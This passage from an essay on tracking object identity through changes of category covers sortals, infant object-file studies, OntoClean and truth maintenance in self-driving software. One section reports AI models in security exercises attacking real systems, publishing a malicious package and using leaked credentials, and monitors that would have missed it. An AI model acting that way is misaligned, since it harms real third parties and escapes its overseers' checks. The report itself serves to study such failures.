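These problems may be special cases of what de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). He points out that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. Many different sets of values fit the same behaviour, even when nobody changes categories.

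If that is right, a system that generalizes well in ordinary cases will probably cope with an ontology shift too. The cyclist example supports this view, because an agent that has learned the value of pedestrians must still decide how much to value cyclists, and it makes little difference whether "cyclist" is a new category or an old one that never came up in training.

The comparison is weaker for ghosts and caloric. Normally, an agent can trust its examples and only has to extend them. After a severe shift, it has to reinterpret them, because what they described may not exist. Good performance on new road users would be encouraging, but it wouldn't test whether the agent can do this reinterpretation.

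### AI models that treated real systems as simulated

In 2026, AI models made a serious mistake about whether their targets were simulated or real, a distinction that determines how much an attack matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts set up a fictional scenario and stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An attack on a simulated company harms nobody, so the distinction mattered as much here as the one between "obstacle" and "person" does for a self-driving car.

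These incidents weren't ontology shifts, because the models could represent both simulated and real systems throughout, and neither category changed its meaning. The models had to correct a belief about an unchanged world, so the incidents are weak evidence of what an agent would do if its goal no longer referred to anything.

These cases are better evidence about holding a category too firmly. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site where Python programmers get most of the software they install. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to read the results as evidence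 of a real system.

The software in Tempe discarded past observations that it should have used. Here, the accumulated context seems to have made the model worse at reading new evidence. A firm initial belief doesn't have to have that effect. Suppose a model starts 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation and then sees ten independent clues, each three times as likely if its surroundings are real. It should end up 98% sure that they are real. But if it explains away each clue as it arrives, it will stay 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation.

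An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. A perfect replica would produce every clue the real internet does, so no clue could count against it. The model should have considered how unlikely it was that anyone had built one. It eventually realized its mistake and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic reran it from parts of the transcript, it usually continued.

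It is less certain that the wrong category caused the harm. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave an early account of three of the incidents. At the time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had decided that it shouldn't have inferred so much from what the models wrote. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic therefore also blames recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

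Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognized as real. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Adding clues that nobody had authorized the attack made the model significantly less likely to continue. The model's harmful mistake was about permission, and better evidence that the company was real would not have corrected it.

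A wrong category can also spread to the system meant to catch the mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because its written reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated and the actions as harming nobody.

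## What keeping an object's identity requires

An agent that keeps an object's history through a change of category assumes it is still the same object. On a road, a continuous path usually justifies this assumption, but not always. In an example from the philosopher Eli Hirsch, a junk car follows a continuous path through a crusher, and at some point stops being a car and becomes a lump of metal and plastic. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to ask if a thing is "the same" without saying "the same what".

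### Whether identity depends on kind

A sortal is a concept, such as "car" or "river", that lets us count things and tell whether two encounters were with the same one. "Red" isn't a sortal, because nobody can say how many reds are in a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* illustrates their role in counting with Gottlob Frege's point that the same thing can count as one deck or fifty-two cards.

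Peter Geach argued in 1962 that identity is relative to a sortal (a category such as "statue"), so that b and c can be the same F but not the same G. If someone melts down a bronze statue and casts another from the metal, the two are the same bronze but different statues. If Geach is right, an agent can't ask whether this is the object it saw two seconds ago until it has chosen a category, and a new category could change the answer.

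W. V. Quine replied that there is only one relation of identity and that Geach's examples compare different things. On this view the bronze makes up each statue in turn but isn't identical to either. Other apparent examples come from ambiguous words. Two people who took "the same bus" may have taken the same route two hours apart.

David Wiggins agrees that identity is absolute but thinks that we always trace a thing as a member of some kind, because its kind determines which changes it can survive. He argues against Geach from the principle that identical things share all their properties. Suppose b and c are the same F, and b is a G. Then b is the same G as b. If c has every property that b has, c is also the same G as b, so b and c can't be different Gs. Geach has to deny that being "the same F" means sharing every property, but then it is unclear why the relation should count as identity.

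Wiggins also separates substance sortals, which apply to a thing for as long as it exists, from phase sortals, which apply for part of that time. A kitten that grows up stops being a kitten but is still the same cat. Identifying the basic sortals is harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wiggins doesn't count "animal" as a sortal and never gives an example of what he calls an ultimate sortal. Some critics doubt that tracking an object requires sortals, since people can point at "that" without knowing what it is, and cats and dogs can follow objects by position and appearance.

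For an agent on a road, the absolute view suggests giving each object one identifier and storing its category as a belief about it. Geach's examples show, however, that one moving shape may need several records. A cyclist is a person and a bicycle travelling together, and both continue to exist when she gets off. Software with a single "cyclist" record then has to assign its history to one of them. If it keeps linked records for the two, it only has to remove the link.

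### How people keep track of objects

In 1992, Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that human vision opens an "object file" for each thing a person attends to. Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026), in *Probing the language of perception*, describe an object file as a representation that keeps referring to an object over time while retaining the object's current and recent features. In the usual illustration, a crowd sees something in the sky and calls it a bird, then a plane, then Superman, while watching the same object throughout.

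In the 1992 experiments, letters appeared briefly inside shapes and vanished. The shapes then moved, and a letter appeared in one of them. People named it faster if they had earlier seen it in that shape than if they had seen it in another one, so they had apparently stored the letter with the moving shape. It remains unclear how much features help determine which object file a new observation belongs to. Caulfield and colleagues investigated whether object files distinguish features that individuate an object from those that don't.

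Experiments with infants test more directly whether movement or kind determines how many objects someone thinks there are. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, used infants' tendency to look longer at unexpected outcomes. Twelve 10-month-olds watched identical toys come out from behind two separated screens, but nothing ever appeared in the gap between them. When the experimenter removed the screens, the infants looked at a single toy for 9.3 seconds on average and at two toys for 7.5 seconds. They had shown no such preference beforehand. They therefore seem to have expected two toys, since one couldn't have crossed the gap unseen.

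In the next experiment, only the toys' appearance and kind indicated how many there were. A toy duck came out from one side of a single wide screen and went back behind it, and then a ball came out from the other side. Other trials used a truck and an elephant. Infants who saw only the outcomes preferred to look at two different toys, so the experiment tested whether seeing the toys come out first weakened this preference. The last row below comes from a later experiment with more familiar objects, such as a bottle and a book.

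| Infants and what they saw first | Looking time, one object | Looking time, two objects | Infants who looked longer at two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, outcomes only | 8.3 s | 11.7 s | 12 of 16 |
| 10 months, one toy at a time | 7.3 s | 10.3 s | 15 of 16 |
| 10 months, both toys together, then one at a time | 6.7 s | 6.8 s | 5 of 16 |
| 12 months, one object at a time | 8.7 s | 7.7 s | 4 of 16 |

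Seeing a duck and then a ball made no measurable difference to the 10-month-olds, but briefly seeing both toys at once did. They had noticed that the toys were different, since infants in another experiment lost interest when the same toy kept appearing but not when two toys alternated. Xu and Carey suggest that infants at first have only the general concept of a physical object and acquire more specific ones, such as "ball", by about 12 months.

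Later work has weakened that conclusion. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) reports evidence that infants of 7.5 and 9.5 months can tell such objects apart when the test is one continuing event. *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects* (Lin, Stavans and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which infants of 9 or 10 months succeeded at the standard task with a doll and a toy dog. They also succeeded with two identical balls when one moved by itself and a hand carried the other. Nine-month-olds succeeded with a duck and a ball if the experimenter named each toy as it appeared. Young infants can therefore use kinds to tell objects apart, but they spontaneously notice only a few broad ones.

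The review also describes an experiment in which twelve-month-olds saw two red cups with different patterns appear in turn on either side of a screen. They weren't surprised when the screen came down and there was no cup, but they were surprised if the same cup had appeared on both sides. The confusing change of pattern had removed even their expectation that something was there.

Lin and colleagues explain this with two mental systems that have to agree before an infant can remember an event. The system that keeps object files counts objects by category, so it counts one cup. The system that predicts physical events also uses patterns, so it counts two. If the counts still differ when the event ends, the infant stores no usable account of it. Xu and Carey instead propose that categories help because infants know that a thing can't change from one kind to another. If so, only lasting kinds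 should help.

To compare the two accounts, Lin and colleagues showed 14-month-olds two cylinders, one of which had supported a base while the other had rested on one. The cylinders otherwise differed only in colour and pattern. The infants later expected two cylinders behind the screen. The difference in role was temporary and did not make the cylinders different kinds of object, so the result suggests that a category can work as a tag that keeps two files apart. A second experiment, in which 9-month-olds first saw groups of similarly shaped objects, also supported this. Each experiment had 96 infants, including those in control conditions.

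The infant results are evidence that noticing a difference, counting objects and remembering them are separate abilities, and that a disagreement about one can destroy the others. They also fit the finding in open-vocabulary tracking that a wrong label can help with matching if it stays the same. Engineers do not have to design agents to work as infants do.

### Which labels can really change

Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty turned distinctions like Wiggins's into OntoClean, a method for finding mistakes in category systems, which they first published in 2000. A property φ is rigid if everything that has it must have it for as long as it exists:

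φ(x) → □φ(x), for every x,

where □ means "necessarily". "Person" is the usual example. A property is anti-rigid if nothing that has it must have it, as with "student" or "pedestrian". Other properties are essential to some things and not to others.

OntoClean forbids placing a rigid category under an anti-rigid one. Suppose a developer files "person" under "pedestrian" because everyone in the training data was on foot. Every person would then have to be a pedestrian, and since a person is necessarily a person, she would also necessarily be a pedestrian. If she got on a bicycle, software built on that hierarchy would have to treat the rider as a new object.

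An agent can use the same distinction to interpret a changed label:

| Change of label | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian to cyclist | She got on a bicycle, one label was wrong, or the detections came from two people |
| Vehicle to pedestrian | One label was wrong, or the detections came from two objects |
| Unknown to pedestrian | The agent learned more about the object, or the detections came from two objects |

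The label "unknown" describes the agent's knowledge, not a kind of object, so gaining or losing that label is never by itself evidence that the object changed.

OntoClean relies on people to decide which properties are rigid, and they may disagree. If someone converts a car into a boat, it is debatable whether the boat is the same object as the car. But such a conversion rarely happens in the few seconds that a driving system tracks a car.

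### Recording what each belief rests on

A truth maintenance system is software that stores the reasons for each belief, so that it can withdraw the right beliefs when a reason fails. Jon Doyle described an influential version in 1979. Each belief has one or more justifications, and each justification lists other beliefs the system must hold and sometimes beliefs it must not hold. For example, a justification for "it will follow the lane" might require the system to believe "it is a vehicle" and "it is in a lane", and not to believe "it is signalling a turn".

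When a belief changes, the system follows these links and checks everything that depended on it. It keeps a belief if at least one of its justifications still holds. For example, it could keep a belief about an object's speed after losing radar if lidar also supports that belief. The system marks unsupported beliefs as "out" but doesn't delete them, so it can restore them if their justification returns.

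This handles the Cleopatra example from belief revision. The belief that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter was based on a novel, so learning from another source that she had a child doesn't restore it.

An agent can't let its beliefs support each other in a circle. Driving software might infer an object's heading by assuming it is a car, then count that heading as evidence that it is a car. If the original evidence for "car" disappeared, each belief would still support the other. Doyle's system accepts a belief only if its support leads back to something outside the circle, which for driving software would be a sensor measurement.

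In Doyle's system, each belief is either in or out, which doesn't suit an agent that is 60% sure of a category. In 1986, Johan de Kleer published a version that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. It can store "if it is a vehicle, it will follow the lane" and "if it is a pedestrian, it may cross" at the same time. An agent can weight these forecasts by its category probabilities, so a new category changes the weights and leaves the forecasts in place.

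A learned forecasting model doesn't produce justifications, but its developer can record its inputs and rerun it with the same history and a different category. This is cruder than following individual justifications, but it is enough to keep the history separate from the category.

### An object relabelled from vehicle to pedestrian

Suppose someone is pushing a loaded cart across a road. A self-driving car has observed the person and cart for 20 frames, or about two seconds, and has labelled them "vehicle". In that time they have moved from 5.7 to 3.0 metres from the edge of the car's lane. The car is 45 metres away and travelling at 15 m/s. In the next frame the label changes to "pedestrian".

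| Belief | What it rests on | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Positions over two seconds | Lidar | Kept |
| Visible size, 1.8 by 0.7 metres | Lidar | Kept |
| Sideways speed, 1.4 m/s | Positions | Kept |
| Full length, 4.5 metres | Visible size and "vehicle" | Withdrawn |
| Smoothed sideways speed, 0.5 m/s | Positions and a vehicle motion model | Recalculated from the positions |
| Will follow the lane | Lane map and "vehicle" | Withdrawn |
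| May enter the car's lane in 2.1 seconds | Positions, speed and "pedestrian" | Added |

Size and speed each appear twice because software often stores a mixture of measurement and assumption under one name. A detector may give a partly hidden "vehicle" the length of a typical car, and a vehicle motion model may treat sideways movement as a brief slip. If the agent kept these figures unchanged when the category changed, it would carry the old category's mistakes into the new forecast, so it needs the measurements behind them.

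At 1.4 m/s the person reaches the lane in 3.0 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.1 seconds. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the person leaves it after (3.0 + 3.5) ÷ 1.4 ≈ 4.6 seconds. The car arrives after 3.0 seconds, so the forecast is that they collide. With the position errors assumed earlier for a tracked pedestrian, a speed estimated from 20 frames has a standard error of 0.12 m/s, which puts the time of entry between about 1.8 and 2.6 seconds.

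If the software resets the history, it needs about another second to reduce the standard error to 0.33 m/s. The car needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s² and the brakes act at once. After that second it still has 30 metres, which is enough. If the label changes again and the software spends another second relearning the speed, only 15 metres are left, which is not enough.

### What the record needs

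An object's identifier has to be independent of its category. Otherwise a car mislabelled as a bus gets a new track, as happens in trackers that match only within a category. The matching step also has to be able to match a relabelled detection to the old record, because an independent identifier doesn't help if the software has already given the detection a new one. Names that include the category, such as "cup-4", should be for display only.

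The example above shows why the agent should store observations as well as conclusions. Without the old positions, it can't undo the smoothing that the vehicle model applied. A bank has the same problem if it labels a transaction "suspicious" but doesn't store its size, as does an assistant that stores a summary of a conversation and discards the text.

An object's record has to show which beliefs depend on its category. Without that, software that reclassifies a "vehicle" as a person can only keep every belief about the object or discard them all. If it keeps them, it will still forecast that the person will follow the lane. Discarding them repeats the Tempe fault, which Uber fixed by making its forecasts use all of an object's previous locations.

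An agent should store a probability for each category instead of a single label, so that one odd frame doesn't overturn the forecast and an unlikely category of vulnerable objects stays available. If software drops unlikely categories to save time, the choice of which to drop should depend on the possible harm as well as the probability.

Merging and splitting records must be reversible. If an assistant merges two people called Ana by writing one combined description, nobody can later tell which allergies belong to which Ana. A safer merge keeps both sets of observations intact and links them, recording the evidence for the link. Removing the link restores the original records, and the agent can then recalculate whatever it derived from the merged record. A tracker can similarly repair an identity switch by moving the detections after the switch to the right track.

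Finally, the agent has to act cautiously while the category is unsettled. In Tempe, the software treated unknown objects as static. A better default is to assume that an unidentified object will continue its measured movement and is as easy to injure as a person. The agent can be cautious without braking hard. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², a car that slows from 20 m/s to 19 m/s shortens its stopping distance from 28.6 to 25.8 metres. If the object turns out to be harmless, and the car takes one second to slow down and another to return to its original speed, it loses about a twentieth of a second.

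These requirements assume that the agent can still describe the object after the change. If the agent's whole ontology is replaced, an identifier may no longer refer to anything, and the theorem about natural latents guarantees a translation between the old and new ontologies only in some cases.

### What it costs

An agent that stores only measurements needs little memory. Suppose each observation is 20 four-byte numbers. Ten observations a second for ten seconds, for each of 200 objects, take up 1.6 megabytes. Adding a 128-by-128-pixel colour image to each observation raises this to about a gigabyte. A household robot that remembers objects for months would have to be selective, for instance by keeping a few different views of each object and discarding near-duplicates.

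Computation grows with the number of possibilities. De Kleer's method has to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no assumptions, which is over a million when n is 20. A single object with eight mutually exclusive categories needs only eight forecasts, but the combinations multiply when the agent is also unsure which detections belong to which object. Practical software has to drop most of these combinations and may drop the right one, but it can reconsider if it has kept the observations.

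False braking is harder to avoid. If a car passes 500 road users an hour and 2.1% of them change category, as in the Lyft recordings, that is about ten changes an hour. Braking hard for each one would be intolerable. If the car keeps each object's history when the category changes, and responds only when that history puts the object near the car's path, it should respond far less often, because it doesn't have to assume that every unidentified object could go anywhere.

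### When a reset is right

A reset is right when the history belongs to a different object. A changed label alone is weak evidence of this, but the position of the new detection can be strong evidence. Suppose a label change from "vehicle" to "pedestrian" is 20 times as likely to be a corrected mistake as a track jumping to another object. Suppose also that the tracker predicts sideways position with a standard error of 0.4 metres, and that if the track has jumped, the other object could be anywhere within a 4-metre range.

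| Distance from the predicted position | Likelihood ratio, same object to jump | Probability of the same object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 3.5 | 99% |
| 1.5 m | 0.0035 | 7% |

The ratio compares the normal density at that distance with the uniform density of 0.25 per metre. At 0.2 metres, the agent should keep the history and correct the category. At 1.5 metres, it should start a new track for the pedestrian and leave the old one with the vehicle, which is probably still nearby. The agent has no reason to delete the old history, because it is still correct for the vehicle.

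An attack on a track can call for discarding only part of its history, and so can ordinary events. When someone gets out of a tracked car, the software needs a separate record for her, but the car's recent position is a good clue to where she started. If the tracking vehicle's estimate of its own location suddenly shifts, every stored position may be wrong by the same amount, and the software may be able to correct them all.

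Deleting the whole history makes sense if the agent can't tell which parts are wrong, or if its owner has to erase personal data. Even then, a driving system should keep a record that something was there. If the agent has no velocity it trusts for the object, it should widen its forecast in every direction rather than assume the object is still.

### Testing with false labels

A developer can test these properties by changing labels in recorded drives, where each object's true path is known. The developer runs the software once with the original labels and again with some of them changed, keeping the sensor data, positions and sizes the same. Useful changes to test include a wrong label in a single frame, a permanent change of label, a switch to "unknown", and the sequence of labels from Tempe.

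Three measurements taken when the category changes would locate most faults: whether the object keeps its identifier, how much its estimated velocity differs from the value in the unaltered run, and how much its forecast error increases. Forecast error should be measured against the object's true path, because a different category can justify a different forecast. If the identifier stays the same and the velocity barely differs but the error jumps, the fault is probably in the forecasting.

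It would still be unclear whether the forecast got worse because of the wrong label or because the software stopped using the history. Two more runs can separate these causes. In one, the developer supplies the forecasting model with the wrong label and the full history, and in the other with the wrong label and no earlier history. The share of the history's benefit that the software retains is then

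(E_deleted − E_actual) ÷ (E_deleted − E_full),

where E is the forecast error in each case. For example, if the error is 0.8 metres with the full history, 1.9 metres without it and 1.8 metres in the software as built, the share is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or 9%. The software has lost almost all the benefit, even if every identifier is correct. If the errors with and without history are about the same, the model was hardly using the history in the first place.

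A system that never cuts a track would do well on all of this, so the test also needs recordings in which the developer has spliced one object's detections onto another's track and the system should cut it. Reporting unnecessary resets and missed jumps separately would prevent a developer from improving one by making the other worse.

The number of label changes tested limits how low a failure rate the developer can claim. If none of 3,000 independent label changes breaks a track, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. Changes in neighbouring frames of one recording aren't independent, so they provide less evidence.

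False labels are also easier to handle than real mistakes, because when a detector changes an object's label, it often changes the object's estimated size, position and confidence too. A developer can make the test more realistic by copying whole errors from the detector's output. A recording doesn't change in response to the car's actions, so testing what happens after the car brakes requires a simulation or a test track.

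### Safety standards and benchmarks

Two safety standards cover this kind of fault in general terms. One, ISO 21448 (2022), deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the intended function is inadequate. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk and look for dangerous scenarios they didn't know about. The Tempe design rule is a good example of such a hazard, because the software was doing what its designers intended.

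UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, helped write it. A developer could include the results of a false-label test in that evidence. Both standards leave the developer to choose suitable tests and justify the limits, so neither sets a maximum acceptable loss of velocity or history after a change of category. Conforming to them doesn't by itself show that a system keeps an object's history.

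No widely used driving benchmark of 2025 or 2026 appears to measure this directly, though several existing tests measure parts of it. Ivanovic and colleagues assigned false labels to road users but examined only the forecasts, and the PercepGuard studies examined only whether a defence would raise an alarm.

The nearest equivalent is the test in *Selective Forgetting*, which varies the names of people and things in a language-model agent's notes. Driving researchers could build a comparable test by adding label changes to existing recordings, such as Waymo's *Motion* dataset.
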